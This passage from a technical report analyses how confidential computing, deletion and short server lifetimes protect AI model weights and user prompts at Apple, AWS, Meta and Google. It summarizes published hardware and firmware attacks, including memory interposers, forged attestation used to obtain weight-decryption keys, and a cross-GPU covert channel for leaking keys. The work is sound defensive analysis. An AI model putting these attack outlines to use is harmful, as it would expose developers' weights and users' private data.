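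PCC users have to trust the server's operating system, which is part of the trusted computing base, unlike the host operating system beneath confidential virtual machines. Apple both writes that operating system and runs the server. PCC protects users' prompts well against curious or careless Apple staff, stolen administrator passwords and later demands for old records, provided that Apple's hardware and signed software behave as described. Its protection against deliberate action by Apple as a company depends largely on the risk of Apple being caught.

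### The AWS Nitro System

Apple could remove administrators' access because it wrote all the software on its servers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) does something similar for customers who run their own software. In its Nitro System, dedicated cards with their own processors handle networking, storage and management, and a separate security chip protects the server's firmware. The hypervisor on the main processor can therefore be very small, and it has no shell and no way for a person to log in. AWS staff manage the machine through a limited set of authenticated and logged commands. According to AWS, none of these commands gives access to the memory of a customer's virtual machine.

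Renting such a machine protects an AI developer's weights and its users' prompts from ordinary AWS administrators. The developer's own administrators can still log in to the virtual machine unless the developer removes their access too.

The security company NCC Group reviewed the Nitro design for AWS and reported in 2023 that it found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims about operator access. AWS has also written the restriction on operator access into its service terms, so a customer has a contract to rely on. But a design review describes the system at one point in time, and doesn't prove to a customer which hypervisor is running under a particular virtual machine today.

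AWS offers attestation for the software that a customer runs on a virtual machine. A virtual TPM called NitroTPM records measurements of the software that the machine has started, and the Nitro System signs them. AWS's key management service can then release a key only if the measurements match the customer's policy. A developer could use this to restrict the key that decrypts its model weights to an image with no remote login and no prompt logging. The developer could also show the signed measurements to its users as evidence that the image deletes their prompts.

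Apple's PCC announcement mentions Nitro attestation as one of the few existing ways to check that running software matches the software that was inspected. PCC's measurements cover the operating system that Apple runs, which researchers can download. Nitro's instance attestation instead covers the customer's image, and AWS keeps the hypervisor underneath it private. In both cases, the company that runs the machines also designed the hardware that signs the evidence.

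### What this means for the weights

Apple's promise of deletion covers only users' data. The announcement says model files have the same integrity protection as the server's code, but it doesn't promise to keep them secret. None of the published reward categories for security researchers mentions stolen weights. Apple had less reason to address the secrecy of model weights, since it owns both the servers and the model that runs on them.

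Some of PCC's measures would still make weights harder to steal. Without a remote shell, an administrator loses the easiest way to copy a model, and code signing stops an intruder from installing their own program to do it. Neither these measures nor confidential computing stops an outsider who takes control of the inference program.

Erasure and target diffusion do very little to protect the model weights, because every server loads the same weights again after a reboot, and a copy from any server is equally useful to a thief.

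## What do short lifetimes add to a system that already uses confidential computing?

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would extend Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to machines in Google's data centres. Those machines handle the most demanding requests, such as tasks that need complex reasoning or the use of software tools. Apple kept all five of PCC's requirements, including the rule that a server keeps nothing from a request after answering it. It also adopted Intel's TDX, NVIDIA's confidential mode for GPUs, and Google's Titan security chip, which helps check each machine's integrity as it starts.

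In its own data centres, Apple designs the chips, owns the servers, employs the administrators and writes the software. On Google Cloud, Google owns and runs the servers, Intel and NVIDIA make the main chips, and Apple still controls the PCC software. Apple can't vet or dismiss Google's administrators. If one of them could read the servers' memory, they could copy a prompt during the seconds it takes to answer, even if the server deleted it immediately afterwards.

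Apple's choice suggests that deletion and trusted computing were enough for machines it owned, but not for someone else's. But the two versions of PCC aren't a controlled comparison, because the processors, the GPUs and some of the models changed along with the owner. NVIDIA's GPUs already had a confidential mode that Apple could switch on, and Apple might have wanted the same protection in its own data centres if its chips had offered it. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Apple is keeping its own servers running alongside Google's, so it evidently still considers the original design acceptable for them.

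Apple still deletes prompts after each request, even though it has gained hardware that hides them from the operator.

### Apple's layers on Google Cloud

Apple says it does "not rely solely on confidential computing technologies" to stop attackers who have privileged access outside the virtual machine, and it mentions side channels in particular. Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, presented the same view at an industry summit that month, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

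Apple therefore treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base, although confidential computing is supposed to protect secrecy even when the host isn't trusted. The host has to meet the same rules on publication and privileged access as the software inside the virtual machine. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google and Apple developed open-source host software so that outsiders can inspect it.

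Two of Apple's other measures show how short lifetimes and isolation can support each other. After a short time, Apple recycles the inference software that users share, though its announcement doesn't specify how long. Apple also keeps the attested keys, which protect users' requests, in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input.

Suppose an outsider takes over the inference program with a malicious request. If the program held the private key, he could copy it and, even after Apple recycled the program, continue to decrypt any requests he intercepted until Apple retired the key. With the key in another virtual machine, he can at most get requests decrypted until Apple recycles the program.

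Apple also tries to keep an attacker from taking over the inference program in the first place. A separate process with a restricted view of the system parses each request's data first. The contents page of PCC's security guide, as captured by ConductAtlas, also lists a worker that only decodes images and video. An attacker who used a malformed image to exploit a bug in the decoder would gain control of that worker, but would need another flaw to reach the model.

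Apple also requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any hardware component that could leak user data if tampered with. Someone who stole one vendor's signing key would still fail the other vendor's check. This partly answers the objection that Apple controlled the attestation keys for its own service, because Apple can't forge evidence from other companies' chips by itself. But Apple still makes the user's device, which checks the evidence.

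Apple also maintains an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. The ledger makes it harder to add an extra machine unnoticed, but it can't prove that nobody has tampered with a listed machine.

The Google Cloud version is a detailed design that has had little outside testing so far, and it is unclear how much of it is in service. NVIDIA described its confidential GPUs as "now used" in PCC when Apple announced the expansion, but Apple said it would add protections gradually during a summer preview, so the service started without all of them. By early October, Apple doesn't appear to have announced that all the protections were active or published the updated security guide it promised for later in the year. None of the chapter titles that ConductAtlas captured mentions Google Cloud.

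### Why attestation ages

NVIDIA describes the attestation exchange as "typically a one-time startup event". The server proves which software it has loaded, then receives the key to the weights. Attestation then adds no delay to individual requests, but the check that justified releasing the key gets older as the server keeps running.

Asking the server for a new report doesn't solve this, because the launch measurement still describes the software at startup and doesn't reveal a later break-in. If a server has been running for 30 days, a report it signed a second ago contains a 30-day-old measurement.

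Each restart removes any malware in the server's memory. The processor then measures the newly started software, and the key service must check that measurement before releasing the key to the model weights again.

That decision may differ from the last one. Since the previous start, the operator may have found a flaw in the image, or the chip maker may have revoked a certificate or fixed its firmware. The key service can refuse to give a new server the key for any of these reasons, but it can't take back a key from a server already running. NIST's zero-trust tenets call for repeated authentication as needed. Restarting a server is a crude way to do this, because it repeats a check that otherwise happens only once.

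Restarting only the inference program achieves less, and this may be all that Apple's recycling does. The restart clears the program's memory, but the virtual machine around it keeps its old measurement and keys. An intruder who has compromised the virtual machine's kernel can take over the restarted program.

Someone also has to make sure the restart happens. In an ordinary short-lived system, the operator's scheduler does this, and users have to trust the operator to run it. With confidential computing, the developer can put the time limit in the measured image, so that the server erases its keys after an hour. Users who can inspect the image can then use the attestation to confirm that the limit exists.

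Such a limit needs a clock that the host can't turn back. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes one, based on a feature of AMD's SEV-SNP that counts elapsed time without influence from the hypervisor. When the virtual machine starts, it sets this clock from an authenticated time signal. Meta uses the clock to reject expired or revoked software, and it could also limit a server's lifetime. An intruder who controlled the virtual machine could still turn off the limit, so clients should also refuse a server whose credentials are too old.

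### Daily and hourly restarts

Suppose the service with 100 servers now runs each one as a confidential virtual machine from the same image. At noon the operator approves a corrected image and removes the old image's measurement from the key service's list. New servers that start from the old image can't get the key, but servers already running it still have the key. The table is calculated for an operator who spreads restarts evenly over the day or the hour.

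| | No scheduled restarts | Daily restarts | Hourly restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers on the old image at 12:30 | 100 | 98 | 50 |
| Last old server shuts down | When someone stops it | Noon the next day | 1 p.m. |
| Remaining exposure, in server-hours | No limit | 1,200 | 50 |
| Key releases per day | None | 100 | 2,400 |

Compared with daily restarts, hourly restarts reduce the remaining exposure by a factor of 24 and require 24 times as many key releases. An operator that knows a flaw is serious can get most of this benefit without a schedule by restarting every server at once. Scheduled restarts help more with the many fixes that nobody considers urgent, and they also remove intruders nobody has noticed.

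Before noon, neither daily nor hourly restarts remove the flaw, because each new server starts from the same approved image, passes the same checks and receives the key. An attacker who needs ten minutes to get back in after each restart controls the server over 99% of the time with daily restarts and 83% of the time with hourly ones.

A flaw in the startup software, such as the one that Sentry described in PCC, is worse still, because each restart runs it again.

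Restarts therefore add the most protection against an outsider who got in once and can't easily return. They protect prompts better than weights, as they do in a system without confidential computing. They add little protection against the operator's administrators as long as the hardware's isolation holds.

### What expires at Meta and Google

Meta and Google also combine confidential computing with deletion in services that handle some of their users' most private data. Meta's Private Processing runs optional WhatsApp features, such as summaries of unread messages. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for assistant features on users' devices.

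| | Private Processing (Meta) | Private AI Compute (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor protection | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP |
| AI chip | NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Google's own TPU, on a hardened platform |
| When access to user data ends | At the end of the session | At the end of the session, until the planned memory feature arrives |
| Other things that expire | Encryption keys for each session, and approval of software | Authorisation tokens for servers |

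#### Private Processing and the stolen report

The protected environment in Meta's design manages no storage, so it has nowhere to keep messages permanently. Meta also wants to prevent an attacker who breaks in later from reading earlier conversations. Deleting the messages isn't enough, because someone may have recorded the encrypted requests on their way to the server. The user's device and the server therefore encrypt each request with a temporary key. Once both have discarded the key, an attacker who breaks in can't recover it to decrypt the recorded requests.

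Meta commissioned two audits before the launch. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. NCC Group found another 21, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. CyberInsider reports that NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and judged the system's privacy strong, but warned about critical dependencies and ways the system could still be attacked.

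One of the high-severity issues would have made short server lifetimes almost useless. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that attestation reports contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the user's device. An attacker who broke into one protected environment could have copied its report and private TLS keys, then set up a fake server anywhere. WhatsApp users who connected to that server would have received a valid report and sent their messages to the attacker.

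Restarting every real server hourly would not have ended this attack, because the fake server wasn't one of them and users' devices couldn't distinguish an old report from a new one. Meta fixed the problem by including a random number from each connection in the report. A stolen report then works for only one connection, so an attacker has to remain in a real server to continue the attack, and a restart can remove the attacker from that server.

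Two other findings concerned information that a server loaded without measuring it:

- *Configuration files.* A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the server load his own code as it started. The code could have copied every message to an outside server while the attestation remained valid. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain.
- *Hardware descriptions.* The host gives each virtual machine tables that describe the available hardware. A malicious hypervisor could have invented a device in these tables and used it to read the virtual machine's memory. Meta's new boot software checks the tables' signatures.

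In both cases the attack happened at startup, so restarting the server would have given the attacker another chance. A new measurement is useful only if it covers everything that can change how the server behaves, or if the server checks the rest before using it.

Trail of Bits also found that the system trusted the patch level the firmware reported for itself. An attacker running old, vulnerable firmware could have reported a newer version. Even a daily check would have missed this, since the firmware could report the same false version every day. Users' devices now read the patch level from a certificate signed by AMD, and WhatsApp's code sets the minimum level they accept.

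Before the launch, Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partially. It left the other eight, all of low or informational severity, unresolved and gave a reason for each. Trail of Bits attributed the problems to Meta's implementation rather than to confidential computing itself, and expected the same problems in other systems. Outsiders still couldn't fully reproduce Meta's virtual machine images from source, so they could only partly check that the running software matched the code they had read.

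Meta acknowledges that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory or its connections to other GPUs. Meta relies partly on their high speed to make eavesdropping difficult. Deleting messages quickly also limits what an eavesdropper could find at any one moment.

#### Private AI Compute and its long-lived parts

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) calls its system "ephemeral by design". The system keeps inputs and results only as long as it needs them to answer a query, and nobody can log in to the servers, even in an emergency. Each server receives credentials to communicate with the others only after it passes attestation.

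Google's AI chips had weaker hardware support for confidential computing than its processors. Google described the hardened TPU platform as comparable to a typical trusted execution environment. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Google and AMD call the newer TPU 8tx the first cloud TPU system with hardware-enforced confidential computing. This implies that earlier TPU systems depended more on Google's own software and procedures.

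Some of the system's most important parts are long-lived. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an NCC Group audit by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), explains that the server receiving users' requests has a long-lived pair of encryption keys. A separate Google service called Keystore holds the private key and uses it on the server's behalf, but only if the server presents a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages all tasks in Google's network. Borg Prime issues these tokens after checking the server's attestation, and they expire after a limited time.

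As with Apple's separate virtual machine for keys, an intruder on the request server can't copy the private key. But anyone who controls Borg Prime can issue new tokens at will, however quickly the old ones expire.

The audit took 100 person-days. NCC Group examined the architecture and selected components, but not AMD's confidential computing platform or the phone apps. Its most notable findings included:

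- a timing side channel in the relay that hides users' internet addresses, which might identify particular users under some conditions;
- ways to overload parts of the system, which didn't affect privacy;
- an omission in the encryption protocol that might permit various attacks, although the auditors couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit it.

NCC Group considered the first of these hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users makes it difficult to match a request to a person.

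Anderson and colleagues concluded that users are well protected from malicious insiders, but not from Google as a whole. Google could have Borg Prime issue fraudulent tokens to a modified server that copied users' data. The auditors thought some such power was unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that process the unencrypted data. Apple's use of several vendors on Google Cloud reduces this problem, but users still have to trust hardware makers.

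#### When the service starts to remember

In September 2026 Google announced a plan to store users' context between sessions. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presents the plan as a way to bring the privacy of a personal device to memory in the cloud. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Private AI Compute has until now erased all context at the end of a task. An assistant that keeps no context can't let a user start a conversation on a phone and resume it on a laptop.

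The planned system keeps each user's data in encrypted storage, and only the user's devices hold the keys. When the model needs the data, the device connects to a protected environment, which decrypts the data, answers the request, saves any new context and encrypts everything again. Along with the plan, Google has published an updated technical brief and the results of another independent audit.

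The stored data may exist for years, but it should be readable only while the server is handling a request. If the design works, neither Google nor someone who steals the storage can read the data between sessions. Encryption would then provide much of the protection that deletion provides now.

It would do less against an intruder inside the protected environment. At present, the intruder sees only the context that users send while they are there. Suppose instead that the intruder intercepts one request from each of 1,000 users who each have 500 earlier exchanges in storage. If the server decrypts a user's whole history for every request, the intruder gets up to 500,000 old exchanges along with the 1,000 new requests. Decrypting only the relevant entries would expose fewer.

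Frequent restarts would become more valuable in such a system, because every extra hour of access could expose years of other people's conversations.

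## How has confidential computing been broken, and would short lifetimes have helped?

Restarts add little protection against the operator as long as the hardware isolates each virtual machine. But since 2024, researchers have repeatedly broken that isolation in the laboratory, on both AMD and Intel processors. Some of the attacks require only control of the host's software, which an operator's administrators already have. Others also require someone to open the server and fit an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module.

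How much a short lifetime would have helped depends on whether the attacker gets the contents of memory during one run, control of a running virtual machine, or the key the processor uses to sign attestations.

### Reading memory during one run

A host can learn a prompt without decrypting anything. TDXRay, a 2026 research tool, records which parts of memory a virtual machine uses while Intel's TDX protects it. A tokenizer looks up fragments of the prompt in a table, so the parts of memory it uses depend on the user's words. TDXRay recovered prompts from a single record of these lookups, with no physical access or special equipment. AMD's reply, also titled *TDXRay*, advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, which follow the same steps whatever secret they are handling. Tokenizers don't normally work that way. The leak exposes prompts rather than weights, because the tokenizer's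 lookups don't depend on the values of the weights.

Skyfall, which researchers made public in November 2026, lets a hostile host read data inside virtual machines that AMD's SEV-SNP protects. It requires control of the hypervisor but not the BIOS, the software that starts the physical machine, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

An attacker with an interposer can watch the wires to the memory instead. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer for DDR5, the current generation of server memory. It cost under $1,000 to build from second-hand parts, whereas an earlier estimate for such equipment was about $170,000. The attack works because memory encryption on these servers is deterministic, so the same data in the same place always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who has matched ciphertexts to known values can recognise those values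 when they appear again.

The researchers used this method to recover a signing key from a program in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. Zen 5 has a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it can't hide the signals on the wires.

Weights are harder to read this way. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as building a dictionary for low-entropy data, which has few likely values. In the running example, a 16-byte block of encrypted memory holds 16 one-byte weights, which have 256^16, or about 3 × 10^38, possible combinations, far too many for a dictionary. An attacker would do better to steal the key that decrypts the stored weights. Still, the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights through ciphertext side channels, so the number of combinations doesn't guarantee safety.

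Deleting prompts quickly limits all these attackers to the prompts that arrive while they are watching. Restarting the virtual machine helps less. The attacker controls the host it runs on, so the break-in time in the lifetime formula is close to zero.

Frequent restarts can make the weights easier to steal. At every start, the decrypted weights pass through the processor's memory on their way to the GPU. If the program keeps no copy there, an attacker who can read only that memory gets one chance to copy the weights from a server that runs for 30 days without restarting, but 720 chances if the server restarts every hour.

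### Taking control of a running virtual machine

#### Attacks through the memory modules

A memory module contains a chip that stores the module's size. In BadRAM, published in December 2024, researchers altered this chip with about $10 of equipment so that the processor treated the module as larger than it was. Two addresses then led to the same physical memory. The host could use the second address to read or replace encrypted data that SEV-SNP should have kept out of its reach, and could make a tampered virtual machine pass attestation. AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory for duplicate addresses at startup.

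Battering RAM, which followed in 2025, gets around such checks with an interposer that behaves normally during startup and creates the duplicate addresses later. It works on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. Keysight (2025) puts the cost of the interposers for Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, at $50 to $1,000, with Battering RAM at the low end. Battering RAM affected SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, which protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. An attacker could also replay old ciphertext to restore the launch measurement of an approved virtual machine after changing its software.

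DDR5 makes the duplicate-address trick impractical, so *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses an interposer to drop selected writes instead. The processor later reads the old data as if it were new, and it doesn't detect the problem because the old data still decrypts correctly. SEV-SNP and TDX stop the host's software from putting old pages back, but they can't check that a memory module is returning the latest version.

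Researchers used the DDRop attack to switch a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. The attacker has to control the server's software and install a memory interposer, which costs under $200 according to the same article. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they slowed the memory down, but this one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install.

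#### Attacks through the host's software

*StackWarp* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, describes a flaw in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 that a hostile host can exploit without extra hardware. A program's stack is the part of its memory that holds temporary values and the addresses to return to after each subroutine. By changing an undocumented control bit, the host can shift the pointer that marks the program's place in the stack, so that the program picks up the wrong values or returns to the wrong place. The host can use this to run its own code inside the virtual machine without reading the encrypted memory.

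Two other attacks exploit the way AMD processors set up their protections. AMD's Infinity Fabric is the network inside the processor that connects its cores, memory and a small secure processor. When the machine starts, the secure processor prepares the table that keeps the host out of protected memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), one of the two attacks, redirected messages on this network so that the secure processor finished setup without putting the protections in place. The host could then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time and needed no physical access.

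The attack in *Mior* (2026), also from ETH Zurich, produces a similar result by redirecting the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The setup checks succeed because the device returns the expected answers, but the real table in memory is never prepared. The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the BIOS, which the operator of a rented server normally has.

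#### Whether a restart removes the attacker

Like an outsider who takes over the inference program, an attacker who controls a virtual machine can make the GPU send back the weights. Destroying the virtual machine ends that control, but the attacker still has the host and can attack the replacement. With Fabricked and Mior, the attacker undermines the protections before any virtual machine starts, so every replacement on that host is unprotected from the start. An interposer also stays in the memory slot until somebody removes it.

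Restarts become more useful once the chip maker releases a fix, because the key service can then withhold the key from any virtual machine that restarts on old firmware.

The physical machines may need restarting too. Shen and Qin (2026) explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that some AMD firmware can load into a running machine, but firmware stored with the BIOS loads only at boot. An operator that replaces only its virtual machines could leave an old BIOS running for months.

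For a restart to help, the fix also has to be available. AMD dated its secure-processor firmware for Mior August 12, 2026, but planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. Until an operator can install all the necessary updates, a restart may put the virtual machine back on a vulnerable host. Customers can't install the updates themselves, because they rent the virtual machine and the operator controls the BIOS.

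### Stealing the key that signs attestations

WireTap (2025) uses an interposer that reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack cost under $1,000 and extracted the key that an Intel server uses to prove it is running SGX. The researchers tested it on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. They told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with this key could pose as genuine SGX hardware while reading the data unencrypted.

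Chuang and colleagues extended the attack to DDR5 and to TDX with the same TEE.fail interposer they used against AMD. On a fifth-generation Xeon, they needed to watch only one signing operation to extract a key that authenticates both SGX and TDX. The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status at the time, so someone checking its certificates would have found nothing wrong. With the key, the researchers could sign false reports on a computer that had no protected environment.

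Suppose a thief extracts such a key from a second-hand server and has also copied the encrypted weights. The thief asks the key service for its random number, then uses the extracted key to sign a report containing that number, the measurement of the approved image and the thief's own public key. The signature is valid and the measurement is on the approved list, so the key service sends the thief the key that decrypts the weights. Meta's fix for stolen reports wouldn't stop this thief, who can sign a new report for every connection.

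To get prompts, the thief would also have to direct users' connections to a fake server. An operator's administrators could do this by changing the load balancer, but someone with only a second-hand machine couldn't.

This theft doesn't involve the service's own 100 servers, so shortening their lives doesn't prevent it. Even if the thief takes the key from one of them, the key belongs to the physical machine and remains valid after the virtual machine is gone. Extracting the key took about 45 minutes, according to a summary in Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, but limiting virtual machines to half an hour would not have protected it.

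Frequent restarts may also make the fraud harder to notice. A false request is one of about 100 key releases a day with daily restarts, but one of about 2,400 with hourly restarts. If restarts are occasional and the key service is offline between them, it can't answer a false request sent during that time.

#### Keys that expire with the firmware

AMD tried to give its attestation keys a limited life. Each processor has a secret root seed, from which it derives a different key for each firmware version. In simplified form, with versions numbered from 0 to 255, the processor hashes the seed 255 − n times to get the value from which it derives version n's key, so 245 times for version 10 and 244 times for version 11. A thief who has version 10's value can hash it again to get version 9's, but would have to reverse a hash to get version 11's. Updating the firmware therefore makes a stolen key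 useless, as long as the people checking attestation reports reject the old version.

Shen and Qin broke this arrangement on an EPYC 7413 processor from the Milan generation, the first to support SEV-SNP. They loaded outdated firmware with a flaw that AMD had briefly acknowledged in 2021. They could then extract the root seed because AMD had protected the chip's fuses against reading but not properly against writing. The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to change its stored firmware, for example through the baseboard management controller, but no physical access.

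An attacker who has the root seed can sign reports for any firmware version, including future ones, so an update no longer makes the stolen secret useless. The seed is unique to one processor and fixed in its hardware, so anyone relying on its reports has to stop trusting that processor. A cautious key service operator might refuse the whole Milan generation, because it can't tell which processors' seeds have already been stolen. AMD acknowledged the first step of the attack and published a security brief on it in May 2026.

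#### Revocation and inventories

A chip maker can revoke the certificate of a machine whose key has been stolen, but only after somebody discovers the theft. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop the Battering RAM attack, says the attack can leave no trace. A stolen key could keep working for as long as the chip maker and the key service accept the machine.

An inventory of trusted machines helps even when nobody has noticed a theft. If an AI service runs on 100 listed processors and its key service accepts reports only from those, a key stolen from any other processor is useless. The thief needs a key from a listed machine, perhaps obtained with a technician's help. Chuang and colleagues suggest such lists, and Apple's hardware ledger serves a similar purpose. The operator has to remove machines from the list when it sells them or sends them for repair.

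### What the attacks did to GPUs

TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's attestation. Chuang and colleagues tested dstack, a toolkit for running software under TDX, by forging the processor's evidence and presenting genuine NVIDIA evidence from a GPU in a different computer. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for language models, passed both the processor and GPU checks while running with no protection. The attack did not extract a secret from a GPU or read its memory.

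Normally, the software in the confidential virtual machine helps establish that the GPU's report comes from the GPU the virtual machine is using. If an attacker can forge the virtual machine's evidence, the GPU's report only shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU exists somewhere. That GPU's protections could be working while the user's data never reaches it.

Neither LeftoverLocals nor the H100 study by Gu and colleagues, which both examined GPUs themselves, recovered weights or prompts from an NVIDIA GPU.

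#### A timing channel between GPUs

Two customers can rent separate GPUs in the same server and still share its main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) showed that one customer can learn something about the other by timing reads of their own data. These reads take slightly longer when the other customer's GPU writes to main memory over a wide range of addresses. The attacker needs no administrator rights and never accesses the other customer's data.

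The researchers tested RTX 6000 Ada, RTX PRO 5000 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. For language models that kept part of their data in main memory, an attacker could use the delays to estimate how long each reply took to generate. When the researchers controlled the lengths of the replies, these estimates ranked the replies with a correlation of 0.99. When the model could stop on its own, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. The attacker could sometimes also tell that a model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. This didn't work for a Mistral model that usually answered at full length.

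Restarting the model did not reliably protect it. The researchers calibrated their method on one run of a model and tested it on fresh runs. For the three larger models, it worked on six of nine runs and failed on the other three because it couldn't separate the requests correctly. It also needed gaps of about two seconds between requests, which a busy service wouldn't provide.

vLLM and LMCache, a standard combination of serving programs, leaked nothing detectable under four different loads. They sent data to main memory in short bursts, whereas the attack requires a sustained flow of about 2 gigabytes per second or more. The attack is therefore much less worrying for large services than you would expect from the correlation of 0.99.

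Two cooperating programs on different GPUs could use the same effect to send messages at 20 bits per second. At that rate, an intruder inside an inference program would need more than 12,000 years to send the running example's terabyte of weights to a neighbour, but only 13 seconds to send a 256-bit decryption key. A neighbour that already had the encrypted weights would need only the key, and neither a one-hour lifetime nor a limit on network traffic would stop the transfer. The operator could prevent it by placing tenants on separate memory controllers, which nearly eliminated the signal in the tests.

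Song and colleagues report no test with NVIDIA's confidential mode switched on, so its effect on the channel is still unknown. The mode might weaken the channel, because transfers through a staging buffer gave no useful signal in one of their experiments, and the H100 also uses a staging buffer in confidential mode. But the buffer in the experiment may not behave like NVIDIA's, and newer GPUs may not need one.

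### Who has to guard the machine?

AMD and Intel usually fix attacks that work through software and decline to fix those that require physical access.

| Attack | Physical access | Equipment | Chip makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Yes | About $10 | AMD firmware update |
| Battering RAM | Yes | About $50 | Outside the threat model |
| WireTap | Yes | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model |
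| TEE.fail | Yes | Under $1,000 | Outside the threat model, no fix planned by AMD |
| DDRop | Yes | Under $200 | Outside the threat model |
| TDXRay | No | None | AMD considers the techniques known and outside its threat model |
| StackWarp | No | None | AMD microcode updates |
| Fabricked | No | None | AMD firmware updates |
| Skyfall | No | None | AMD microcode, with platform firmware planned for November 2026 |
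| Mior | No | None | AMD firmware, with platform firmware planned for December 2026 |
| Root-seed theft on Milan | No | None | AMD security brief on the first step |

The exceptions suggest that how difficult a flaw is to fix matters too. AMD could add a check for BadRAM to its firmware, but no update can add freshness checks to memory hardware that lacks them. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the technical paper for SEV-SNP already excluded physical attacks. Intel likewise said that TEE.fail didn't change its position. Both companies had therefore told customers about the limit before researchers exploited it.

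Chuang and colleagues object that chip makers rely on the operator to guard the hardware, while many services use confidential computing so that their users don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, even one at home. The Secret network shared one master key among all its participating machines, and the researchers obtained it by attacking a single machine. An AI service that shares one decryption key among all its servers has the same weakness.

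*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that secure enclaves separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. Physical attacks partly undo that separation, because a cloud provider that can open the server can also undermine AMD's or Intel's protections. Ordinary attestation doesn't show the customer where the server is or who can open it.

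Keeping servers in guarded buildings stops hobbyists and makes theft harder for outsiders. It is less effective against people who work there or can compel the operator to let them in. KU Leuven's examples are data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance. An interposer costs very little compared with the value of an AI developer's model, so an attacker's main obstacle is getting access to the machine.

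Proof of location would let a customer refuse machines outside approved data centres. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes tying a confidential virtual machine's evidence to that of a TPM in the same physical machine, so that a key stolen from a computer at home isn't enough to pass as a machine in an approved data centre. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. These measures work well against a stranger with a stolen key, but the customer has to trust the cloud provider to register its machines honestly and guard them.

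Another remedy is to require several roots of trust, as Apple does on Google Cloud. But two valid signatures can come from different machines, as the borrowed NVIDIA report shows, so the evidence must also prove that the processor, the GPU and any separate security chip are in the same server.

Better memory encryption would remove the weakness itself. Intel's earlier SGX design for personal computers protected against replay and did not use deterministic encryption, but it supported only about 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up these protections on servers to support up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't update the encryption engine in existing processors, so operators would need new processors to regain those protections.

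## What does each approach cost, and on which hardware is it available?

Confidential mode makes each server slower, and frequent restarts take servers out of use for part of the day. An operator can make up for either by running more servers, so the two approaches can be compared by the cost of the extra servers each requires.

Published figures for the slowdown from confidential computing range from about 1% to more than 60%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests on a single H100 on Google Cloud. At ten requests a second, Mistral-7B took 21.8% longer on average to produce the first token and 21.1% longer to finish the reply. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, at five requests a second, the waits were 27.8% and 27.2% longer.

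With confidential computing on, throughput, measured in tokens per second across all users, fell by 15.0% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the loss by the throughput with confidential computing on, not off. Its percentages are therefore the extra capacity an operator would need to make up the loss, or 18 to 22 more servers for every 100.

The larger model, Qwen, also reached its limit sooner in confidential mode, where throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds in normal mode. An operator who tested only under light load could easily buy too few servers.

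NVIDIA reports that Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98% of their normal performance in confidential mode. It tested Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, and throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. NVIDIA's results table doesn't include time to first token, for which Wang and colleagues measured some of the largest delays.

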